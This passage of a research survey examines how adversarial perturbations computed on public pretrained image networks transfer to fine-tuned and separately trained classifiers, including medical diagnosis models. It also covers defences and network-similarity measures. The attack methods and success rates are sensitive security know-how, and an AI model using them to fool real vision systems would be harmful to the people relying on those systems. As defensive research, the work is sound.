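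Zhang, Song and colleagues had reported the opposite effect on fragility. Fine-tuning a house-number network to read MNIST digits raised accuracy under direct FGSM attack from 50.9% to 85.0%. Much of the disagreement is probably because their comparison model was trained from scratch on only 600 images and because FGSM is a weak attack.

### Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning

Ban and Dong used their finding about early layers to build a universal perturbation δ. It makes the first layer's response as large as possible, on average over ImageNet photographs:

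maximise E[ ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² ]

The attack is meant to flood the first layer with activity that hides the useful features. The strongest version also optimises the perturbation δ on images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, to make it depend less on ImageNet's pixel statistics. The perturbation budget was 0.05, about 13/255. The table gives the average error of fine-tuned models on ten tasks. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.

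| Backbone | Ban and Dong's attack | Best older universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (SimCLR) | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | 95.3% | 77.7% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On house numbers, error was 95.3% with ResNet-50 but only 11.4% with ResNet-101.

An attack's success against the original network was a poor predictor of its success against fine-tuned versions. On ResNet-101, a standard universal perturbation produced 88.1% error on ImageNet but 43.9% on the fine-tuned tasks, while the basic form of Ban and Dong's attack produced 37.4% on ImageNet but about 67% on those tasks. Ban and Dong attribute the difference to gradient alignment, which is how similar an attack's gradients are from one image to the next. Their attack scored 0.61, and the seven older methods scored between 0.0008 and 0.12. But among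 the older methods, the one with the lowest alignment had the highest success after fine-tuning, so alignment can't be the whole explanation.

Later work showed that the first layer is not always the best one to attack. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared three attacks on vision transformers after full fine-tuning, with perturbations limited to 10/255. The table gives average error over ten tasks.

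| Attack | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained with MAE | Pretrained with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong: first layer, one perturbation for all images | 34.4% | 94.7% | 23.0% |
| Naseer and colleagues' feature distortion: eighth layer, one per image | 93.6% | 71.4% | 82.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues: chosen layers, one per image | 96.4% | 94.8% | 88.1% |

Zheng and colleagues' method lowers the average cosine similarity between each patch's original and changed features, starting with the first layer. If the average stays at 0.25 or above, the method attacks all the layers from a third of the way up, finds the four whose features moved most, and attacks those four again. The easiest layers to disturb were the first three with MAE, layers 7 to 9 with DINO, and the last two with the network trained on labels.

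Ban and Dong would expect those last two layers to be among the ones that fine-tuning changes most, but attacking them worked well. An attack's success therefore depends on how far the attacker can move a layer's features, as well as on how stable the layer is. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the layers whose features moved furthest on the public backbone also succeeded most often against the fine-tuned target, so an attacker could choose layers without seeing the target. The published figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results.

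The attack also worked on other tasks with MAE backbones, although it perturbed only a square region of each image. It lowered a standard object detection score from 51.5 to 35.6 and a standard score for labelling every pixel from 48.1 to 15.5.

Xia and colleagues tried to make their attack work despite unknown changes to the weights. They studied the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public network for outlining objects, and three systems that other researchers had adapted from it. Their attack maximises the change in the encoder's final features, but adds randomly weighted changes from the earlier layers to imitate the effect of fine-tuning. It starts from a universal perturbation computed in advance. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

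| Target | No attack | MI-FGSM | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans (overlap score, higher is better) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| Shadows (error, lower is better) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Camouflaged objects (similarity score, higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

MI-FGSM did almost as well as the new method on camouflaged objects, where the images resemble SAM's training data. The new method helped most with CT scans and shadows. The random weighting accounts for nearly all the gain on CT scans, since it alone lowered the score to 6.3, while the universal starting point alone lowered it only to 37.5. These systems had adapted SAM's encoder with LoRA or similar added modules, so the results do not show how well the attack works after full fine-tuning.

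### Medical image classifiers

Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers often start from ImageNet weights. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, found that an attacker can fool the resulting classifiers without access to patient images, which are confidential. They fine-tuned Inception-v3 to classify skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal scans, and computed universal perturbations using 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

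The table gives the share of medical images for which the perturbation changed the classifier's answer. For the fine-tuned models, the perturbation's norm was 4% of the average image's norm for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. The perturbations used on the models trained from scratch were twice as large.

| Images | Fine-tuned from ImageNet | From scratch, perturbation twice as large | From scratch, random noise of that larger size |
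|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | about 80% | 50.0% | 7.3% |
| Chest X-rays | about 50% | 22.2% | 0.4% |
| Retinal scans | 40–60% | 75.3% | 9.9% |

The rate for X-rays could not rise far above 50%, because the perturbation made the classifier call most images normal and only half of the test images showed pneumonia. The classifier was still missing most of the pneumonia cases, so the result is more serious than the rate suggests.

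Minagi and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in place of medical images but computed the gradients on the fine-tuned medical classifier itself, so this was not a surrogate attack. Their experiment shows that keeping the medical images secret is not enough to protect a classifier whose weights are public, but not that an attacker could succeed with only the original ImageNet weights.

Training from scratch made the skin and X-ray classifiers harder to fool but gave the retinal classifier no clear protection. Perturbations made from ImageNet photographs fooled the retinal classifier trained from scratch as often as ones made from retinal scans, so inherited weights can't explain its weakness. Training from scratch also took six times as many passes through the data and lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 87.7% to 79.2%, but accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed.

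Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested transfer from a surrogate to a separate target model in ophthalmology, radiology and pathology. They found that ImageNet pretraining could increase transfer "dramatically", and that the increase was larger where pretraining improved the models' performance more. The developers with the most to gain from ImageNet weights may therefore also be the most exposed to transfer attacks.

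Pretraining increased transfer even when the surrogate and target had different architectures. Such models can't have started from the same weights, so shared weights can't be the only cause. Training on the same images may have given them some of the same sensitivities.

### What makes the inherited weakness smaller?

Full fine-tuning helps most against attacks that were already fairly weak. Zheng and colleagues tested the same three attacks on models adapted in different ways. The table gives the average error across all tasks and pretraining methods.

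| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| Naseer and colleagues | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Full tuning reduced the strongest attack's effectiveness by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in some cases. For house-number classifiers with a DINO backbone, that attack caused 37.1% error after full tuning, compared with 78.0% after LoRA and 90.3% after AdaptFormer.

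Longer fine-tuning does not reliably remove the weakness. Ban and Dong fine-tuned a model on STL10. After 5 passes through the data, the model correctly classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of attacked ones. After 19 passes, clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%.

**Distance between the old and new tasks** tends to make ordinary attacks transfer less well. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that attacks on an MNIST classifier worked better from a parent trained on other handwritten digits than from one trained on house numbers. The weaker results of MI-FGSM on CT scans and shadows fit the same pattern. But distance doesn't make the target safe. When Zhang, Sang and colleagues attacked fine-tuned models directly, those whose tasks were furthest from ImageNet lost the most accuracy, and the most distant lost almost all of it. A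 model can be very fragile, but in different directions from those the attacker finds on the original backbone. Xia and colleagues' results on CT scans suggest that a better attack can overcome much of the difficulty of transferring to a distant task.

The evidence for **robust pretraining** is stronger. Zheng and colleagues attacked models fine-tuned from a transformer trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% after LoRA, compared with an average of over 90% for ordinary backbones. The drop is large, but the comparison is not exact because the robust transformer had a different architecture from the others.

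Robust pretraining can reduce clean accuracy. When Zhang, Sang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under direct attack on cars from 18.6% to 45.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.3% to 61.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 1.3% to 66.1% without lowering clean accuracy.

**Training against the inherited weakness** can add to this protection. Zhang, Sang and colleagues start from a robustly pretrained backbone and add a penalty during fine-tuning for features that change steeply:

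minimise classification loss + λ · average of max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

The maximum is over all permitted changed versions x′ of each image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Compared with robust pretraining alone, adding the penalty raised accuracy under direct attack from 66.1% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.5% to 53.5% on cars. These tests used the same tiny budget as before, so they provide little evidence about larger perturbations.

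Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on images perturbed by their own attack. On CIFAR-10, a model pretrained with labels then classified 90.5% of clean images correctly, and 87.8% of images under that attack at 10/255. Training on Ban and Dong's perturbations gave higher clean accuracy, at 97.7%, and 97.9% accuracy against Ban and Dong's attack, but only 26.3% against Zheng and colleagues' attack. A developer who trains against one inherited weakness can therefore leave others in place.

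## Does the attack work on models trained separately, on other images or tasks?

Attacks computed on ImageNet networks fool some models built for other images and tasks. The damage ranges from almost complete failure to a loss of a few percentage points. The most affected models were often trained on ImageNet too, so it is hard to tell whether the attack works because ImageNet features are general or because both networks were trained on the same photographs.

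A target model can be pretrained on ImageNet without sharing the surrogate's weights. Suppose the attacker's surrogate is VGG-16, and the target is a ResNet-50 that its developer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on birds. The two networks were pretrained separately, but on the same photographs and labels.

### Object detectors and street scenes

Naseer and colleagues used their VGG-16 feature attack against two systems that do more than classify images. RetinaNet draws boxes around objects and names them, and SegNet-Basic labels every pixel of a street scene. RetinaNet's score is mean average precision (mAP), which counts a box as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true one.

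| Target | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (mAP) | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |
| SegNet-Basic (pixels labelled correctly) | 79.70% | 52.48% | 32.59% |

Cleaning up the images first did not help much, and JPEG compression had almost no effect. Strong smoothing worked best for RetinaNet. It raised the score from 22.75 to 32.21 under the weaker attack but only to 9.56 under the stronger one, and it lowered the score on normal images to 42.79. The paper gives no results for random noise of the same size, so some of the damage may not come from VGG-16's features.

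Naseer and colleagues mention RetinaNet and SegNet as examples of networks that developers pretrain on one dataset and fine-tune on another, so RetinaNet was probably pretrained on ImageNet. It is less clear whether SegNet-Basic was, because it is a smaller version of SegNet and the paper doesn't say which weights it started from. If it was trained from scratch, its loss of 47 percentage points is the best evidence in the paper that the attack works on unrelated models.

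The attack was much weaker against ImageNet classifiers trained on perturbed images. The next table shows accuracy before and after the attack at 16/255.

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3% → 5.1% | 90.2% → 54.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0% → 13.6% | 96.9% → 75.3% |

Like VGG-16, all four networks were trained on ImageNet, so common training images do not guarantee that an attack will transfer. The feature attack also lost its advantage over label-based attacks here. MI-FGSM, a label-based attack also computed on VGG-16, lowered the accuracy of the more resistant Inception-ResNet-v2 to 64.2%, 11 points lower than the feature attack did.

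### Where the 99% success rate comes from

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports success rates of about 99% using generators trained on images from other domains, but the surrogates and targets were all ImageNet classifiers.

Even among ImageNet networks, success depended on the architecture. With VGG-16 as surrogate and a perturbation limit of 10/255, a generator trained on paintings changed the predictions of VGG-19, a very similar network, on 98.97% of images, but changed ResNet-152's on only 47.90%. Training the generator on ImageNet photographs instead gave 99.44% and 52.64%, so the choice of training images made little difference. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and a limit of 16/255, the paintings generator succeeded on at least 98.9% of images against each of three other ImageNet networks.

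The harder test used CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs for which each target model's prediction changed at 10/255.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

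When the surrogate and the generator were both trained on chest X-rays, the attack beat noise by 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 on the other two targets. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion were measured at a perturbation budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changed between 40% and 61% of answers.

CheXNet was not completely independent of ImageNet either, since its developers started from ImageNet weights. The DenseNet-121 target had the same architecture as CheXNet and a similar training history, yet it was the hardest of the three to fool. Training on very different images can apparently remove much of the advantage that a shared history gives the attacker.

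### ImageNet attacks on seven other datasets

An attacker with a public ImageNet network needs transfer in the opposite direction, from ImageNet to other domains. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on seven datasets at 10/255, using generators trained only with ImageNet photographs and ImageNet networks. The table gives the target models' accuracy under the basic form of their attack. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are each averaged over three classifiers.

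| Images | No attack | VGG-16 as surrogate | DenseNet-169 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 57.38% | 72.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 22.47% | 38.99% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 69.45% | 69.80% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.03% | 90.44% | 86.12% |
| Birds | 86.9% | 47.9% | 30.1% |
| Cars | 93.6% | 59.9% | 34.4% |
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 45.4% | 23.3% |

With VGG-16 as surrogate, the attack greatly reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR classifiers and those for birds, cars and aircraft, but had little effect on the other two. With DenseNet-169, the classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft lost far more accuracy than the others. Chance does not explain these differences, because when the researchers trained the VGG-16 generator five more times from different random starts, the results varied by less than two percentage points in most cases.

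The feature attack lowered accuracy by 8 points on STL-10 and 6 on house numbers. Noise may account for most of these small losses, but the study did not measure its effect separately. PGD aimed at VGG-16's ImageNet labels, an ordinary label attack of the same size, lowered accuracy by only 3 points on STL-10 and 1 on house numbers.

The attack method mattered as much as the surrogate. The next table gives the average accuracy of the nine classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, with VGG-16 as the surrogate for every attack.

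| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| Lu and colleagues' feature flattening | 86.3% |
| PGD on ImageNet labels | 84.3% |
| The 2019 paper's generator | 69.9% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues' basic generator | 51.1% |
| The same generator with attention | 40.7% |

Feature flattening lowered accuracy less than PGD did, so using features instead of labels isn't enough to make an attack transfer. The strongest combination was the attention variant with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, which lowered average accuracy to 20.8% and accuracy on aircraft to 10.7%.

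Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained generators against four surrogates at once and found that this improved transfer compared with VGG-16 alone. Compared with the attack on DenseNet-169 alone, the basic attack on four surrogates left the two CIFAR classifiers about 17 percentage points less accurate, but it did less damage to the one car classifier and the one aircraft classifier for which they report both attacks.

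### Had the targets already learned from ImageNet?

Zhang, Li and colleagues don't say which weights their target models started from, but there are some clues. They built the classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft with the method in *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2019). This method adds a second training task to a standard backbone, using images that have been cut up and rearranged, so that the network learns to notice small details.

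These classifiers almost certainly started from ImageNet weights. They rescale their input with ImageNet's colour averages and standard deviations, as ImageNet networks do. The method also usually trains the classification layer ten times as fast as the rest of the network, which makes sense if only that layer is new. The bird dataset has only about 30 training images per species, very few for training such large networks from scratch.

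The other four classifiers came from *pytorch playground*, a public collection of ready-made models for beginners, and were probably trained from scratch. They rescale their input differently, and the STL-10 classifier is only 77.59% accurate, while Ban and Dong's fine-tuned model reached more than 95% on the same dataset.

If this is right, much of the success on birds, cars and aircraft may come from the networks' shared ImageNet pretraining. Zhang, Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 fit this explanation. The basic attack from VGG-16 worked about as well on the ResNet-50s for birds, cars and aircraft as on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. It removed 66% of the ImageNet network's accuracy, compared with 63% for birds, 58% for cars and 69% for aircraft.

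In another experiment, they replaced the ImageNet surrogate with a bird classifier and trained the generator on bird photographs. In the table, the figures for cars and aircraft are each averages over two classifiers, and the ImageNet figure is an average over seven.

| Target | No attack | Attack from the bird classifier | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 92.0% | 57.9% | 34 |
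| ImageNet | 74.2% | 44.2% | 30 |
| Cars | 93.2% | 68.3% | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 54.6% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 82.6% | 11 |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 71.4% | 6 |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 91.7% | 4 |

A small dataset of birds was enough to do considerable damage to classifiers of cars and aircraft, although Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude from the weak results on CIFAR that an attacker needs a large dataset such as ImageNet. The three kinds of target damaged most were the ones trained on ImageNet, and the bird classifier was almost certainly trained on it too. The attack may have worked on features that all these networks kept from ImageNet.

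### Image size, architecture and number of classes

The two groups of targets also differ in image size, so a shared history isn't the only possible explanation. The targets for birds, cars and aircraft use images of 448 by 448 pixels, while the CIFAR and house-number images are 32 by 32 and the STL-10 images are 96 by 96. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that small images produce coarser features in the middle layers, making those features less like the ones from ImageNet images.

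**Image size** also affects how strong an attack can be. In Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum model, a deliberate perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise does for a CIFAR image, and about 776 times as far for a bird photograph of the size used here. Large images could therefore be easier to attack even if the two networks had nothing in common.

But size does not explain the differences among the small images. CIFAR-100 and house-number images are the same size, yet the attack from VGG-16 lowered accuracy by 52 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 6 on house numbers. STL-10 images are larger and come from ImageNet, but accuracy on them fell by only 8 points. The attack can therefore fail even on photographs like those the surrogate was trained on.

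**Differences in preprocessing** explain only a little. When VGG-16 was the surrogate, the random-normalisation variant, which partly imitates how the small-image classifiers rescale their input, lowered those classifiers' accuracy by another 2 to 5 percentage points.

Similarity in architecture helps to explain which surrogate works best. The small-image classifiers resemble VGG, and VGG-16 was a much better surrogate than DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft are ResNet variants, which have connections that skip over layers, as DenseNet does. DenseNet-169 was the better surrogate for them. The pattern fails for STL-10 and house numbers, where VGG-16 had little or no advantage.

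**The number of classes** probably matters too. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar images of the same size, but the attack from VGG-16 removed 39% of the ten-class model's accuracy and 70% of the hundred-class model's. With more classes, the boundaries between them tend to be closer together, so a smaller shift in the features is enough to change the answer. The bird, car and aircraft datasets each have 100 to 200 classes, many of which differ only in details.

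All these differences coincide with the likely difference in ImageNet history, so the benchmark cannot show how much each one contributes.

### Newer attacks on the same benchmark

Most later work still uses these datasets. *NAT* follows Zhang, Li and colleagues' procedure for birds, cars and aircraft but omits the four datasets of smaller images. *AIM* (2025), which guides its generator with an additional image, also tests three datasets, with VGG-16 as surrogate and a budget of 10/255. *IDATA* (2026) runs its main experiments on ImageNet and adds tests on birds and cars. Its diffusion-based attack is unrestricted (it has no fixed limit per pixel), so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

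Benchmarks limited to birds, cars and aircraft include the target models most likely to have been pretrained on ImageNet and leave out those most likely to have been trained from scratch. A higher score on these benchmarks could mean that an attack transfers better across domains, or only that it is better at fooling models pretrained on ImageNet.

Two attacks from 2025 cover all seven datasets. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* tests several versions of a generator trained against transformers that learned without labels. The version that combines the transformers' features was the strongest overall, but a version using only DINO did better against one of the car classifiers. Since these surrogates did not learn ImageNet's labels, an attacker evidently doesn't need a surrogate trained with the same labels as the target.

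*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an attack meant to make the target model predict a class the attacker chooses, which earlier cross-domain attacks had not done. The attacker supplies an example image of that class, and the generator picks out its important features and adds them to other images. The generator learns only from ImageNet, without prior knowledge of the target's classes. The paper reports that targeted attacks are feasible across domains, but the targets include the same kinds of bird, car and aircraft classifier, so the result does not settle the question of shared history.

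Wang and colleagues' large benchmark measures attack success only on ImageNet classifiers, so the high success rates of recent methods such as OPS don't show how well those methods work on classifiers for other domains.

Tests on commercial services are more realistic, but attackers usually don't know how the target was trained. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) attacked online image-recognition platforms at low cost and found success rates high enough to take seriously. More accurate targets were not necessarily harder to fool, and no platform was the most robust against every kind of attack. These results show that separately trained systems can be vulnerable in practice, but they don't show whether ImageNet features are the reason.

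### What happens when only the ImageNet history changes?

The best evidence on the effect of shared pretraining comes from medical images. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova and colleagues trained networks for three medical tasks, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They tested attacks on every combination of surrogate and target, keeping the task and training images the same so they could measure the effect of ImageNet pretraining.

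Each pair in the next table consists of an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121, which cannot share weights because their architectures differ. The scores measure how reliably the target ranks diseased images above healthy ones. A perfect score is 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the target tends to rank healthy images higher. The perturbation budget was about 2.6/255.

| Target | Surrogate | Eye scans | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
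|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| From scratch | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| From scratch | From scratch | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On eye scans, attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target were either both pretrained or both not. A pretrained surrogate lowered the pretrained target's score by 0.70 but the non-pretrained target's by only 0.15. Very little of the drop was due to noise. When the researchers randomly shuffled the perturbation's pixels in a separate test, scores fell by no more than 0.01.

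The effect was smaller on chest X-rays and absent on lymph node tissue, where pretraining had not improved the classifier. When the architectures matched, pretraining even made attacks on the tissue classifiers less effective. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when pretraining helps it more. In that case, shared pretraining would help an attacker only if the target still relies on the features it learned from ImageNet.

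The same pattern appeared when the target's developer had a small private dataset. Bortsova and colleagues trained targets on about a tenth as many images as the surrogates, with no images in common. For eye scans, an attack made on a surrogate with a different architecture lowered the target's score from 0.88 to 0.45 when both networks were pretrained, but only from 0.61 to 0.60 when both were trained from scratch. However, the target trained from scratch was already a poor classifier, so it had little accuracy to lose.

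In all these tests, the surrogate had been trained on the same medical task as the target. An attacker who relies on the generality of ImageNet features has only the original ImageNet network. Zhang, Sang and colleagues came closer to this situation by computing a single perturbation for all images on an ImageNet network. It hardly affected the models trained from scratch, but such a perturbation is usually weaker than one computed for each image.

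A cleaner test would use a stronger feature attack on pairs of targets with the same architecture, training images and image size. One target in each pair would be fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and the other trained from scratch. The surrogate would need a different architecture, so that it could not share weights with either. Random noise of the same size would show how much damage is possible without using the surrogate's features. Cars and aircraft would suit this test well, because ImageNet weights hardly improved accuracy on them in Kornblith and colleagues' tests. If the attack did much more damage than noise to the targets trained from scratch, a shared ImageNet history could not explain the difference.

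## Which kind of similarity between two networks matters for an attack?

An attack transfers when the surrogate and the target respond to the same small changes in an image. Gradient similarity measures this directly, by comparing the pixel changes that raise each model's error. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most widely used score of feature similarity, compares which photographs in a set each network represents as similar. Two networks can score almost 1 on either measure and close to 0 on the other.

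### What CKA measures

To compute CKA, researchers run the same n images through both networks and record the features in two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per feature. They subtract each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, then define linear CKA as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

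where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each network has only one feature, CKA is simply the square of the correlation between the two.

With more features, CKA is easier to understand using two other tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each has a row and a column for every image, and each entry is the dot product of two images' features, which is large if the network gives the images similar features. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each written out as one long list. The networks can have different numbers of features because the size of the tables depends only on the number of images.

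CKA ignores rotation, because rotating all the features leaves every dot product the same. It also ignores uniform scaling, because multiplying every feature by 5 changes the top and bottom of the formula equally. Stretching only one feature does change the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues kept this sensitivity on purpose, because a measure that ignored every reversible linear change would give the same score to any two layers with at least as many features as there are test images. With such a measure, telling apart two layers as large as VGG-16's conv3.3 would take more than 800,000 images.

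CKA has a milder problem of the same kind. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the ordinary version approaches 1, even for unrelated random numbers, when there are many more features than images. A corrected version, which can range from −1 to 1, avoids this. The correction matters most for the large middle layers that attackers often use.

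Used with care, CKA gives sensible results for the comparisons it was designed to make, such as matching the layers of two networks that started training from different random weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues also found that early layers learn similar features on different datasets while later layers do not, which agrees with Yosinski and colleagues' copying experiments.

### What gradient similarity measures

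Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss on the same image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure how well the two agree with the cosine of the angle between them:

R = g_s·g_t / ( ‖g_s‖ ‖g_t‖ )

This cosine follows from a short calculation. For a small image change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ·g_t. Suppose that the budget limits the total length of δ to ε. The attacker's best choice on the surrogate is then δ = ε·g_s/‖g_s‖, which raises the target's loss by

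ε · ‖g_t‖ · R

A white-box attacker, who has the target's own weights, would move along g_t and raise the loss by ε·‖g_t‖. R is therefore the share of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. An R of 0.3 is far above chance, because for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, two gradients with unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/388.

Most of the attacks on images limit each pixel separately, which changes the calculation slightly. With FGSM's step, the share becomes

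( Σᵢ sign(g_s,ᵢ) · g_t,ᵢ ) / Σᵢ |g_t,ᵢ|

In the earlier four-pixel example of fine-tuning, the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.91, and the old attack keeps 85% of its strength under a per-pixel limit. These two measures are usually close, but they can differ a lot when a few pixels dominate one of the gradients.

R is a relative measure, so the actual rise in loss also depends on ‖g_t‖, the size of the target's own gradient. Two targets can have the same R with a surrogate, yet the loss of one can rise ten times as much because its gradient is ten times as large. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, gave targets smaller gradients and made them harder to fool. They compared gradient sizes only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

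Their experiments did find that gradient similarity correlated with transfer, but on handwritten digits and Android malware, not ImageNet networks. They also point out that an attacker cannot measure R against a hidden target, because computing R requires the target's gradient.

The calculation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the distance the attack moves the image, which becomes less plausible at budgets such as 16/255. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies gradient similarity together with smoothness, meaning how slowly a model's gradient changes as the image changes. It gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on both. One of the terms subtracted in this bound is proportional to √(2 − 2s), where s is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. The term is zero if the gradients always point the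 same way, but because s is a minimum, one badly matched image weakens the bound for all images.

Training that makes a surrogate smoother can also make its gradients less similar to the target's. Attacks transfer better from surrogates trained to resist very small perturbations than from ordinary ones, but worse from those trained to resist large perturbations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that as the training perturbations grow, the surrogate becomes steadily smoother and its gradients become less like the target's. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss in similarity when the perturbations are small, but not when they are large. They attribute the loss to the perturbed training images, which come from a different distribution than the target's. Four common training techniques that alter the images or labels, including pasting part of one photograph into another, also lowered gradient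 similarity. Two public networks trained on the same photographs may therefore differ in how well they work as surrogates because of how their developers prepared the images.

### How a pixel change reaches the target's answer

Feature-based attacks don't use the gradient of a loss on labels, so the calculation needs one more step. Let J_s be the surrogate's Jacobian at a given image, a table that records how fast each feature changes as each pixel value rises. Let J_t be the same table for the target. To first order, a small change δ moves the two sets of features by

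Δz_s ≈ J_s δ and Δz_t ≈ J_t δ

An attack that maximises squared feature distance on the surrogate chooses the δ that maximises ‖J_s δ‖². This equals δᵀ(J_sᵀJ_s)δ, so the choice depends only on the matrix J_sᵀJ_s. How far the same δ moves the target's features depends on J_tᵀJ_t in the same way. If the two matrices are similar, a δ that greatly changes one network's features will also greatly change the other's.

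Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, use this table to compare networks around a single image. They point out that the usual similarity scores rely on natural images that are far apart, and that networks that agree on those images can differ sharply in sensitivity to small distortions. Their method searches for the two distortions on which a set of models disagrees most. In a test on four simple models of early vision, this pair separated the models clearly, while random distortions hardly did. The method also found differences between ImageNet networks with different architectures, and between ordinary networks and ones trained to resist attack. Attacks also use carefully chosen distortions, on which networks may differ far more than on random ones.

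A large shift in the target's features still has to affect its head. Let h_t be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to its features, which depends on the head. The rise in the target's loss is then about

h_t · (J_t δ)

and the pixel gradient is g_t = J_tᵀh_t. Gradient similarity therefore takes account of both the backbone and the head, whereas any comparison of features alone leaves out the head.

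Suppose the target's features are an exact rotation of the surrogate's for every possible image, so that f_t(x) = Q·f_s(x), where Q is the rotation. Then J_t = QJ_s, and the two feature shifts have the same length but point in different directions. If Q is a quarter turn in two dimensions, a surrogate shift of (0.6, 0) becomes a target shift of (0, 0.6). This shift can change the output of a target head that uses only the second feature, but not of one that uses only the first. Even when the shift affects the head's output, it changes the prediction only if it overcomes the margin.

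Classification heads can cause disagreement in practice too. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) re-examines a claim that networks trained to resist attack become highly similar. It confirms that their features are similar in some settings, though not consistently across datasets, but finds that their predictions did not become more alike as the networks became more robust. The disagreements arose in the classification head, and retraining it made the predictions agree more. On ImageNet, by several measures, two networks' features were more similar on images where the networks gave different answers than on images where they agreed.

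### Two small examples where CKA misleads

CKA can be high when an attack fails to transfer and low when it succeeds. In each example below, the surrogate's only feature is the pixel x₁, and the attacker wants to raise the target's output by changing the image by a length of at most ε.

| Target's features | What the target's head reads | CKA | Gradient similarity | Share of possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
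| x₁ + 10x₂ | its only feature | 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| x₁ and 20x₃ | x₁ only | 0.0025 | 1 | 100% |

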